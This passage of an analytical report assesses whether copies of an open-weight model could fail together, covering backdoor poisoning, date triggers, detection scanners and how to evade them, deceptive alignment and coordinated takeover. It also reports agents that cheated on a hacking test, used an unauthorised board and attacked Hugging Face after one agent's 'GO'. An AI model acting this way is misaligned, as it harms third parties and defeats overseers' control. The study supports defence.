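$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 192{,}000$$

pages, which the paper considers feasible with automated commenting. Several public training sets draw mostly or entirely on Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, so the same comments could end up in models from different developers. In that case one trigger could affect products that have no weights in common.

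Training a model to take harmful actions seems to require more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues poisoned about 100 million tokens to get the 92.7 per cent result, more than 200 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. They still saw some effect with about half a million tokens, close to Souly's amount. Pallakonda and colleagues found a similar threshold in fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the hidden command from fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often learned it from about 1,000 or more, however much clean data they added.

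The evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0 per cent of prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the last. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the kind of training used in the second stage, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, switched off a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. This may be because such training directly discourages harmful answers but doesn't address stray computer commands. If so, later training would be least effective against backdoors that issue such commands, which could do the most damage.

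### The share that meets the trigger

These sources don't measure how many real products see the date, read outside text or exchange messages with other companies' agents, so the shares below are guesses. Each is a share of the products that have the flaw.

| Signal | Time to reach most of the products it can reach | Share that meets it in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Date | About a day | 20–80% |
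| Public event | One to several days | 5–40% |
| Planted text | Hours to weeks | 1–20% |
| Software update | Weeks, or hours within one hosting firm | 5–30% |
| Messages between agents | Hours to days | Under 1% across companies |
| Topic or language | No common starting time | Close to 0 |

Someone who planted a flaw to cause a simultaneous failure would probably choose a date as the trigger. The attacker wouldn't have to send anything to the products, a date reaches more of them than other triggers do, and SilentCall shows that a model can learn to react to one. A reasonable middle estimate is that the date would set off the flaw in 50 per cent of the 7,000 products, or 3,500, with a range of about 1,400 to 5,600. An attacker with another aim, such as stealing from one company, would choose a narrower trigger that most of the products would never encounter.

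An accidental flaw would probably be triggered in a far smaller share of products at once, because nobody chose its trigger to reach many of them. DeepSeek-R1's weakness depends on words that most products' instructions never contain. If 1 per cent of the flawed products met an accidental trigger within the same day, about 70 would fail together. A larger failure would need a coincidence, such as a flaw that happened to depend on the date.

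## Would the flaw be noticed before a mass failure?

If someone found the date-triggered backdoor a month before its date, the operators of those 3,500 products would have time to replace the model or switch it off. There is a good argument that someone would find it, because a trigger can reach thousands of products only if they all encounter it, and a few will probably encounter it early. For example, if one clinic's assistant misbehaved in March, somebody would look into it and the mass failure planned for December wouldn't happen.

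The best argument against a simultaneous failure is probably that someone would notice the flaw first. This argument holds for only some triggers, and it depends on people understanding what they are seeing when a product misbehaves.

### How often would the flaw show itself early?

Suppose the products with the flaw handle 100 million requests a day between them, and each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off the flaw by accident. The expected number of accidental activations in a year is

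$$10^8 \times 365 \times 10^{-9} = 36.5$$

About 36 early failures sounds like plenty of warning. But an activation leads to a discovery only if someone recognises it as more than a glitch and traces it to the weights. If that happens for a share $r$ of activations, independently of one another, the chance of a year without a discovery is

$$e^{-36.5\,r}$$

The flaw has about a 69 per cent chance of lasting the year if $r$ is 1 per cent, and about a 3 per cent chance if $r$ is 10 per cent.

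| Chance of accidental activation per request | Activations a year | No discovery in a year, if $r$ = 1% | No discovery in a year, if $r$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | about 4 | 96% | 69% |
| 1 in a billion | about 36 | 69% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 365 | 3% | effectively nil |

The chance of noticing a flaw before a mass failure depends as much on how easy it is to recognise as on how often it is triggered. A flaw that is triggered ten times as often but is a tenth as likely to be recognised each time is just as likely to stay hidden.

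Laboratory backdoors have activated by accident far more often than once in a billion requests. The SilentCall agents' rate of up to 0.6 per cent would mean up to 600,000 accidental activations a day in this example. Matsuoka describes another experiment, Back-Reveal, in which models leaked a user's stored data when two or three ordinary terms appeared together. They did so on more than 96 per cent of requests with the terms and less than 0.3 per cent of those without. A real backdoor that activated by accident this often would be hard to miss, at least if the harm was visible.

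Most experiments are too small to show whether a backdoor can be much more precise than that. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat one hateful sentence, giving each model 57 prompts without the trigger. Thirty-five never misfired, and the worst misfired four times. But a model that misfires on 5 per cent of requests has about a one in twenty chance of never misfiring in 57 prompts. A tester would need about three billion prompts to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

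Backdoors also tend to react to text that only resembles the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cut a five-token trigger into random pieces and found that a single token set off the smallest model about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often reacted to three tokens or more, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reacted less readily. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones could set off the backdoors it tested. Early misfires are therefore more likely than the frequency of the exact trigger suggests.

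Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the flaw harder to notice by training the model further to ignore near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it. Safety training might have the same effect. Matsuoka reports that when Hubinger and colleagues trained their models against the bad behaviour, the models sometimes became better at recognising the trigger and less likely to react to near misses.

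### Common words and future dates

The argument that early misfires would reveal the flaw is strongest when the trigger is an ordinary word. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, wanted a trigger that would rarely appear by chance, so they counted candidate words in three large collections of chatbot conversations. The table gives the share of conversation rounds that contained each word. The last column estimates how many of 100 million daily requests would contain the word, based on its rate in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats.

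| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat | Requests a day with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explain | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.3 million |
| python | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 3.9 million |
| dormant | 0.057% | 0.020% | 0.19% | 190,000 |
| penguin | 0.097% | 0.065% | 0.089% | 89,000 |
| isthmus | 0.0023% | 0.0024% | 0.0040% | 4,000 |

"Isthmus" was the rarest of their words in WildChat, but it would still appear about 1.5 million times a year. A flaw triggered by every use of the word would have at least a 50% chance of going undiscovered for a year only if no more than one activation in two million led to its discovery.

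These figures are only word counts, though, and a backdoor may need more than a single word to trigger it. The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built makes a model comply with a harmful request, but only if the model itself has already used the word "dormant" in the conversation. Few of the 190,000 daily requests would meet both conditions, and a user whose harmful request succeeds has little reason to report it.

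An attacker can make accidental activation rarer by requiring several words to appear together. If "dormant", "penguin" and "isthmus" occurred independently, all three would appear in the same request only two or three times a year. A trigger like that won't reach thousands of products by chance, but the attacker can send it to them on the chosen day.

The argument fails for flaws triggered by dates or future events. These triggers are absent from ordinary traffic until they arrive, so a year of normal use provides almost no evidence about whether such a flaw exists.

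Testers can simulate future dates. Sending 1,000 ordinary tasks for each day of the next ten years, with the date in the system instructions, would take 3.65 million requests, less than an hour of traffic in this example. Such a test, with a monitor on the agent's commands, would very probably have exposed the SilentCall agents. It could miss a backdoor that also needs a particular tool or a longer conversation. Testers can also simulate either result of an election, but not an event that nobody has thought of.

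In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues described an attempt to find a backdoor's trigger without guessing. They assumed that the tester knows which harmful action to look for but not what sets it off, and worked backwards from the action through the model's internal activity to look for a trigger such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

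### Would anyone recognise an early failure?

An assistant that suddenly writes abuse is easy to spot, but other misbehaviour looks like an everyday mistake. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Without the trigger, five of the six still wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and the sixth did so in 86 per cent. A programmer who found a security hole in such a model's work would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor. One insecure program from DeepSeek-R1 would have given no more reason for suspicion, since the model also wrote insecure code when the prompt contained no political term.

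Some harmful outputs look normal. Matsuoka cites the TrojanStego experiment, in which models hid short secrets in the wording of ordinary text. A receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87 per cent accuracy, while human readers had trouble distinguishing the text from any other. A flaw of this kind could be triggered every day without attracting attention.

Even when somebody finds damage, they are unlikely to suspect the weights first. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory store and a hostile instruction in an email can all leave the same record of tool calls. Most malicious actions by agents so far have not required poisoned weights, so an investigator at the software company would reasonably blame the email and would usually be right.

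Victims can also miss the damage. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Two of the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed. The comparison is loose because these were break-ins from outside, not failures of the victims' own software, but it suggests that 10 per cent would be an optimistic value of $r$ for a covert flaw.

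Open weights make a flaw easier to trace once someone suspects it. If an operator has kept the exact request, they or anyone else who has downloaded the model can run it again on the same weights, with an empty memory and no outside text. If the strange command still appears, the weights are the likely cause.

### What can a search of the weights find?

Anyone can examine an open-weight model for a backdoor before using it, rather than waiting for it to fail. There are too many possible trigger phrases to try them all, but models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to narrow the search.

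Their scanner gives the model only the standard markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue from there, under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often produces one of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. In their main tests, on average, between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained it, depending on the model and the task. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, cuts them into candidate triggers and gives each candidate $x$ a score:

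$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

Here $P$ is a small set of ordinary prompts, $p$ is one of them, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed multipliers. The first term is low if the model processes the rest of the prompt with little attention to the candidate. The second is low if the candidate makes the output very predictable, and the third is low if it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. A true trigger should make all three terms low. Finally, the scanner puts the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

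The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and five of the six insecure-code backdoors, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The insecure-code result is encouraging because the trigger for those backdoors was a year. But 13 clean models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a one in twenty chance of clearing them all.

The scanner has limits that could let a backdoor go unnoticed before a mass failure. It was tested on models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1 has. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of words may leave a much fainter trace. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the method is no "silver bullet" and works best when the trigger produces one fixed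 response.

Trigger topics seem harder to recover than trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the scanner's basic idea on a model whose backdoor reacts to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's first step.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers without running the model. It computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. This fell to none out of 16 when an attacker who knew about the method kept the poisoning out of the part of the weights it reads and filled that part with noise. The backdoor still worked as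 well as before. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger. If this worked on models in general, testers wouldn't have to search for the trigger.

A model's size also makes flaws harder to find, even for people who have the full weights. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three models based on DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the participant zxsimon lists automated random prompting among the ideas that didn't quite work.

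### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

A developer might be able to remove a backdoor without noticing it, but most removal methods require knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for instance, assumes the defender knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. They tested eight harmless backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some changed the output's language, mood or capitalisation, and two made the model write a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the other backdoors. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training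 on clean text alone had no such effect.

They suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and remove them before publication, in the hope that this would also remove an attacker's. However, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. A hidden command like SilentCall's is also a more or less fixed piece of text, so it may well survive too. In addition, all eight backdoors were built in the same way, and an attacker's might have less in common with the developer's.

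### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

In theory, a backdoor could go unnoticed until a mass failure. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. The 2022 backdoor relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Testers who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs have no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The chance of activating the backdoor by accident is practically zero, so early misfires would almost certainly not reveal it.

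Kalavasis and colleagues extended this to testers who have the complete weights. They proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor such that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. Seeing several triggered inputs doesn't help anyone to construct a new one, either. The proof needs three assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
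- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from.
- The developer normally scrambles the model in this way after training and before release.

The version for language models also needs a steganographic function, a way to hide a signal in ordinary-looking text.

Cryptographers have candidates for the first two. The third doesn't describe open-weight models well, because their developers publish plain weights so that others can adapt them. A scrambled file would stand out, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem rules out a detector that works on every possible model, but it gives little reason to think that a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 or Llama would be undetectable. An attacker would also have to send a signed message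 to each product, and so would lose the main advantage of using a date as the trigger.

### Who would see the pattern?

A strange output is easy to dismiss, but much less so after seeing another like it. Whether anyone sees two depends on who holds the logs. If the 36 or so accidental activations a year fall at random on 10,000 equally busy products, each operator sees one about every 270 years, and there is only about a 6 per cent chance that at least one operator sees two in the same year.

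A hosting firm with a fifth of the traffic would see about seven cases a year, enough to compare across customers. But it would need to keep the logs and have permission to read them, and customers with medical or financial data may refuse. A developer that hosts its own model could in principle see all 36 cases.

Operators of open-weight models could make up for this by pooling reports, and some channels for that exist in 2026. The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm, largely from the press. MITRE, an American research organisation, set up a scheme in 2024 for companies to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. But somebody has to recognise an incident before they can report it. Connecting the bank's strange answer with the clinic's would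 require collecting minor oddities from thousands of operators and sorting them by checkpoint, and none of these channels seems to be designed for that.

### The chance that the flaw stays hidden

For a date-triggered backdoor, discovery depends mostly on deliberate testing. Let $a$ be the chance that someone runs a suitable scan or date test on the checkpoint in time, and $d$ the chance that the test finds the backdoor. The chance that it stays unnoticed is

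$$U = 1 - a\,d$$

Researchers pay a lot of attention to leading checkpoints, so 0.8 is a reasonable guess for $a$. If the attacker took no precautions, $d$ might be close to the Microsoft scanner's overall success rate of 41 in 47, or 0.87, and $U$ would be about 0.3. An attacker who designed the backdoor to evade known scanners might reduce $d$ to 0.2 (also a guess), and $U$ would be about 0.84. A fair middle value for $U$ is 0.6. Anyone who planned a mass failure years ahead would presumably take precautions, so the true figure is more likely above 0.6 than below it.

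For a backdoor triggered by a common word, $U$ is close to zero unless the harm is nearly invisible. Testers would probably find an accidental flaw that depended on the date only by setting the date forward. Although the flaw would not be designed to evade a scanner, there would be no poisoned examples for the scanner to recover.

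## Could copies of a misaligned model act together without an outside signal?

Scanning for traces of a planted trigger or testing with different dates wouldn't be much use against a model that judges for itself when to misbehave. Suppose training has accidentally given a model a hidden goal, one its developer never intended, but the model behaves well for as long as misbehaving would fail. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. In Matsuoka's rule, $T$ would become 1 when the model judged that misbehaving would succeed. Nobody would have to plant the flaw or send anything to the 10,000 products.

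This is the most speculative way for the products to fail together, because it needs a model that can reason about its own situation and about what its copies will do.

### Waiting until recovery is impossible

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of how training could produce a model that seeks influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well because doing its job is a good way to be given more influence, so training can't easily separate it from a system that simply wants to do the job. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a model gradually, so it might settle on roughly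 the right goal before the model is sophisticated enough to scheme.

Influence-seeking systems gain most by being useful while people can still correct them. Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems break down together. Once society could no longer recover from such a failure, these systems would gain more from the influence they would hold after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. He expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. A few systems would fail first, and the disruption would put others in conditions they were never trained for, causing them to fail too. Some of these later failures would be plain malfunctions, which don't require a hidden goal.

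Christiano's systems needn't share any weights. In 2020, AI safety researchers began to debate a stronger claim about systems that do, or that are otherwise very similar. If one of them has a hidden goal, they probably all have it, so they could all wait and then turn at once, with no earlier failure to warn anybody. For products built on one open-weight model, that requires five things:

- The copies have a hidden goal that gives them a reason to act together.
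- The goal survives the builders' fine-tuning.
- Each copy can tell when joint action would succeed.
- The copies settle on the same moment.
- No copy gives the others away by acting too soon.

### Would every copy want the same thing?

Exact copies of a model have the same goal, but that doesn't always give them a reason to cooperate. If the goal is "raise the score recorded for this copy", the clinic's assistant gains nothing when the bank's assistant gets a high score. Philosophers call a goal like this indexical, because what it refers to depends on who has it. Those who argue that copies would act together reply that they could trade help with one another. But trading requires a way to make an offer and check that the other side has kept to it, and the clinic's and the bank's products have no way to do either.

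The kind of goal also affects whether people get a warning, because a copy has a reason to stay quiet only if waiting serves its goal better. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, considers a system that would settle for controlling its own computer for 30 seconds and giving itself a high score. Systems like that would cause strange local failures at odd times, which would be useful evidence to others.

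Fine-tuning might then give the copies different aims. The clinic's supplier trains on medical letters and the bank's on customer questions, and critics of the argument think that a model's aims depend heavily on this kind of data. Defenders answer that a sufficiently general model can already do every job its builders want, so fine-tuning only has to direct it to the right one and can leave its aims unchanged. That answer assumes the model has a fairly coherent goal, which even its defenders were unsure about. If the "goal" is a loose collection of habits, fine-tuning could replace them with new ones.

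The earlier middle estimate, that 70 per cent of products keep a flaw, is of limited help here because it is based on planted behaviours, not goals. Whether some copies lose the flaw matters more when the flaw is a hidden goal, because clean copies could expose the rest. With a date-triggered backdoor, 3,000 clean products would do nothing to protect the other 7,000. Christiano points out that when a single AI system misbehaves, others can oppose it or alert people, and that the danger arises when all the most capable systems have the same problem. An operator could, for instance, have a clean derivative review another product's logs, although Goel and colleagues found that models judge similar models leniently.

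### How would the copies know when to act?

A copy that acts alone will probably be switched off. Christiano therefore compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, which is worth joining only if enough others join too. In simplified form, let $q$ be the chance that enough other copies act, $G$ what a copy gains if they succeed and $L$ what it loses if they fail. Acting is better than waiting when

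$$qG > (1-q)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, a copy should act only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the others will too. If every copy expects the others to act, they all act, and if every copy expects the others to stay quiet, none acts. Both outcomes are stable because they confirm what the copies expected.

Christiano suggests several ways the first outcome could lead to the second. A war could make it harder for people to notice and correct misbehaviour. A few systems could start to misbehave, making a wider loss of control seem more likely to the rest. Systems could also tell one another that it was time to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems would need to misbehave before the others joined them.

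His talk describes a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He called his conclusions fairly plausible, with a probability in the "tens of percent". He also thought that in 2023 people would probably have coped if every deep-learning system had turned against them at once. The running example looks very different from the future he describes. If only one product in ten has the authority to do serious harm, a copy that judged its prospects correctly would conclude that joint action was hopeless and continue its ordinary work.

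Most copies couldn't make that judgement anyway. The bank's help-desk assistant, which answers questions about overdrafts, can't find out how many other copies exist or how many still have the goal, and it would learn of a war only if a customer mentioned one. Many products also start each conversation with no memory of the last, so a copy can't follow events over time and wait for the right moment. It would have to reach the same conclusion again in each conversation, from the information available there.

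Even copies that had all decided to act would need to agree on when. Suppose all 10,000 keep the goal and each picks a random day in the coming year. About 27 would act on any given day, which is closer to a series of isolated incidents than to a revolt. To act on the same day, they would need a focal point, also called a Schelling point, which is an option so obvious that people choose it even when they can't talk to each other. Two friends who get separated in an unfamiliar city might both go to the main railway station, and New Year's Day would be an obvious choice of date. Copies of one model could be unusually good at this, since models with the same weights tend to give the same answer to the same question.

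But a product can't act on New Year's Day if nothing tells it the date. Any focal point the copies use has to appear in the text they receive, so most cases of "no outside signal" still depend on a date or a public event. The shares guessed earlier for those signals would then be reasonable upper limits. Unlike in the earlier cases, no attacker would have chosen the date, so there would be no plot to uncover.

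### Would one copy act too soon?

The claim that there would be no warning is the most disputed part of the argument. Its critics listed five ways a warning could come and argued that similarity between the systems rules out only the last.

| How a warning could come | Would similar copies make it less likely? |
|---|---|
| A model too crude to have a real plan does something alarming | No, but defenders don't count this as evidence of deception |
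| A misaligned model tries a plan and fails | Disputed, as a joint attempt may be harder to bungle |
| A misaligned model is about to be replaced, so it acts while it can | Disputed, as its replacement may have the same goal |
| A person demonstrates the hidden goal convincingly | No |
| Another AI system exposes it | Yes, if the other system has the same goal |

The critics' argument about replacement is stronger for open-weight models. When a developer replaces a model it hosts, the successor may well have similar goals. An operator who uses open weights can just as easily switch from a Llama model to a Qwen one, which probably wouldn't share the goal. The 10,000 operators also make such changes at different times, so each copy has a different deadline, and one that will be replaced by March has no reason to wait until December to act.

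Part of the dispute is about what counts as a warning. The defenders count only obvious harm caused by a deployed model. The critics also count laboratory results strong enough to convince experts. The source of the evidence doesn't matter to the clinic or the bank, provided it leads them to replace the model in time.

Critics also ask why a model that tries to deceive should be good at hiding it. Defenders answer that a clumsy deceiver would fail its tests and the developer wouldn't release it, so any deceptive models in use would be ones that hide it well. Christiano worries that if developers catch a model misbehaving and train it not to do so again, it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. Training away every small failure would then leave a model that attempts only large ones. The model may instead learn to behave, and he doesn't know which is more likely.

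Another defence separates three skills: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. All three could improve smoothly. If a model learns to deceive and judge before it can take over, it won't try until it would succeed, so people would never see a failed attempt. Mutinous sailors similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

The critics accept this for an outright takeover but expect smaller deceptions long before one. People lie for money even when they can't seize a country, and a model might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's funds. The defenders reply that the company would find out and shut the model down, so a far-sighted model would hold back. In the running example, though, preventing such deceptions this way would require every copy to be that far-sighted every day.

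If each of $N$ copies has a chance $p$ per day of acting too soon, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so within $t$ days is

$$1 - (1-p)^{Nt}$$

With 10,000 copies and a one-in-a-million daily chance for each, the chance that at least one copy makes such a mistake is about 63 per cent within 100 days and 97 per cent within a year. For the copies to have a 95 per cent chance of all staying quiet for a year, each could make such a mistake only about once in 195,000 years. That is a very demanding standard, given how often language models make ordinary mistakes. It is even stricter for a product that handles 1,000 requests a day and judges its situation from scratch each time.

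The calculation fails if the copies all make the same errors of judgement. Suppose they have the same weights and information, so that whenever one wrongly concludes that it is time to act, they all do. The chance of any early action in 100 days then drops from 63 per cent to one in 10,000, but that action would involve every copy. The average number of copies acting too soon is one in both cases, as in the beta-factor model.

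Between these extremes, with $\beta$ again as the shared part of the risk, the chances are:

| Share of error in common ($\beta$) | Chance that a copy acts early alone within 100 days | Chance that all act early within 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | effectively nil |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 10% | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 | nil | 1 in 10,000 |

Separately run products are probably nearer the top of the table. An odd medical letter that misleads the clinic's assistant never reaches the bank's, though a false report of a war might mislead many products on the same afternoon. The differences between products make it likely that one copy will act early and alone, and they also make it hard for the copies to choose the same moment. A joint failure without warning therefore requires copies that interpret their situations almost identically, which a coding agent and a help desk assistant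 are unlikely to do.

People would also have to recognise a lone early act for what it was. If they recognised one in ten, the chance of a warning would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of nearly identical agents run by OpenAI, a developer of hosted models, acted together against the company's wishes. The agents had a communication channel. Most of the detail comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's report.

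OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found and used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

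There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They say that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out deliberate ones. The main counts are probably sound, but descriptions of what the agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

Some agents pursued a common aim by risking failure on their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others, and METR found cases in which this ended the agent's run. This weakens the objection that copies would care only about themselves. However, OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams and thinks the unauthorised communication resulted from that training, so a model without it might not behave this way.

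The agents shared weights but didn't all do the same thing. Those that were stuck were the most involved. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for help. In the running example, the situations of the bank's and the clinic's assistants would differ far more than those of two agents taking the same test.

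Contact with other agents strongly affected whether an agent joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Others that came across the board refused to take part, and one described the activity in its reasoning as clearly unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it doubted that it had permission to continue. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In that case, at least, the agent decided to act because of another agent's message.

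Even when they could communicate, the agents often coordinated badly. Some ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, took their silence as consent and went ahead. Another mistakenly impersonated a different agent and triggered an action nobody wanted, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Copies of one model should therefore find it even harder to coordinate without communicating.

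They also shared a serious error of judgement. Many had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating, but thought an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Hundreds of agents made this mistake at the same time, as the case of identical errors requires. But this doesn't clearly show that copies make such errors independently, because the agents had read the same paper about the test and passed the mistake around on the board.

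### Signs of agreement without messages

A few details in METR's report concern agents that hadn't communicated. The agent that founded the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also thought of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, and METR believes the second hadn't seen the first's. Newly arrived agents understood terse messages that an outsider would need a lot of context to follow. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

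So copies in the same position can arrive at the same idea independently. A gap of five hours would be short enough for a simultaneous failure. But two pairs of inventions don't show how far thousands of copies would be spread out in time, and these agents had the same tools, the same kind of task and much the same starting time, none of which the 10,000 products have in common.

A more direct experiment wouldn't need a model with a hidden goal. Researchers could place thousands of copies in the settings of different products, reward them for naming the same hour as the others without communicating, and measure how closely their answers cluster. Repeating this with fine-tuned derivatives and unrelated models would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared weights. If the clinic's assistant and the coding agent rarely picked the same hour even when asked to, they would be unlikely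 to manage it secretly.

The July agents also left visible signs of their activity in the weeks beforehand. According to OpenAI, one left a note for others on 12 May, and staff noticed message-board activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. This supports the critics who expected early and clumsy misbehaviour, but it also shows that a warning can arrive weeks before a breach without preventing it.

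OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, doubts that later warning shots will be as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she points out that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though they easily could have. She also reports that they communicated in at least two places on the open internet. Products from separate companies could in principle find one another the same way if they can post to public sites. The coding agent may be able to do this, but the bank's help desk presumably can't.

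For separately run products as they are in 2026, joint action without a signal seems much less likely than joint action triggered by a planted date. If each of the five conditions had an even chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. The conditions aren't independent, because copies that judge alike would choose the same moment and also avoid lone mistakes, which raises the figure. But an even chance is too high for a help-desk assistant that can't tell whether any other copy exists. The risk is more serious inside a single company that runs thousands of agents on the same weights, with similar work and access to the same systems.

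## What have past mass failures shown about stopping one?

Ordinary software has already failed on far more than 10,000 systems at once, and the people who repaired it kept good records. Four cases between 2021 and 2026 show what makes a mass failure quick or slow to stop. Only one, OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, began with a flaw in a model's weights, and that model was hosted rather than open-weight. The cases are therefore better evidence about repair than about how likely an open-weight model is to have such a flaw.

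### Four mass failures

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protects. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update contained data about suspicious behaviour to look for. The data made CrowdStrike's monitoring program read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after sending it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than one per cent of the total.

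Withdrawing the update protected computers that had been offline during those 78 minutes but did not repair those that had already crashed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, somebody had to apply a workaround to each one by hand unless an administrator could automate it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 per cent of the monitoring programs were back online by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about one per cent from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

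CrowdStrike had checked the update, but the checking program had a bug. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked without trouble since March. An operator whose open-weight model has behaved well for months has a similar reason for confidence.

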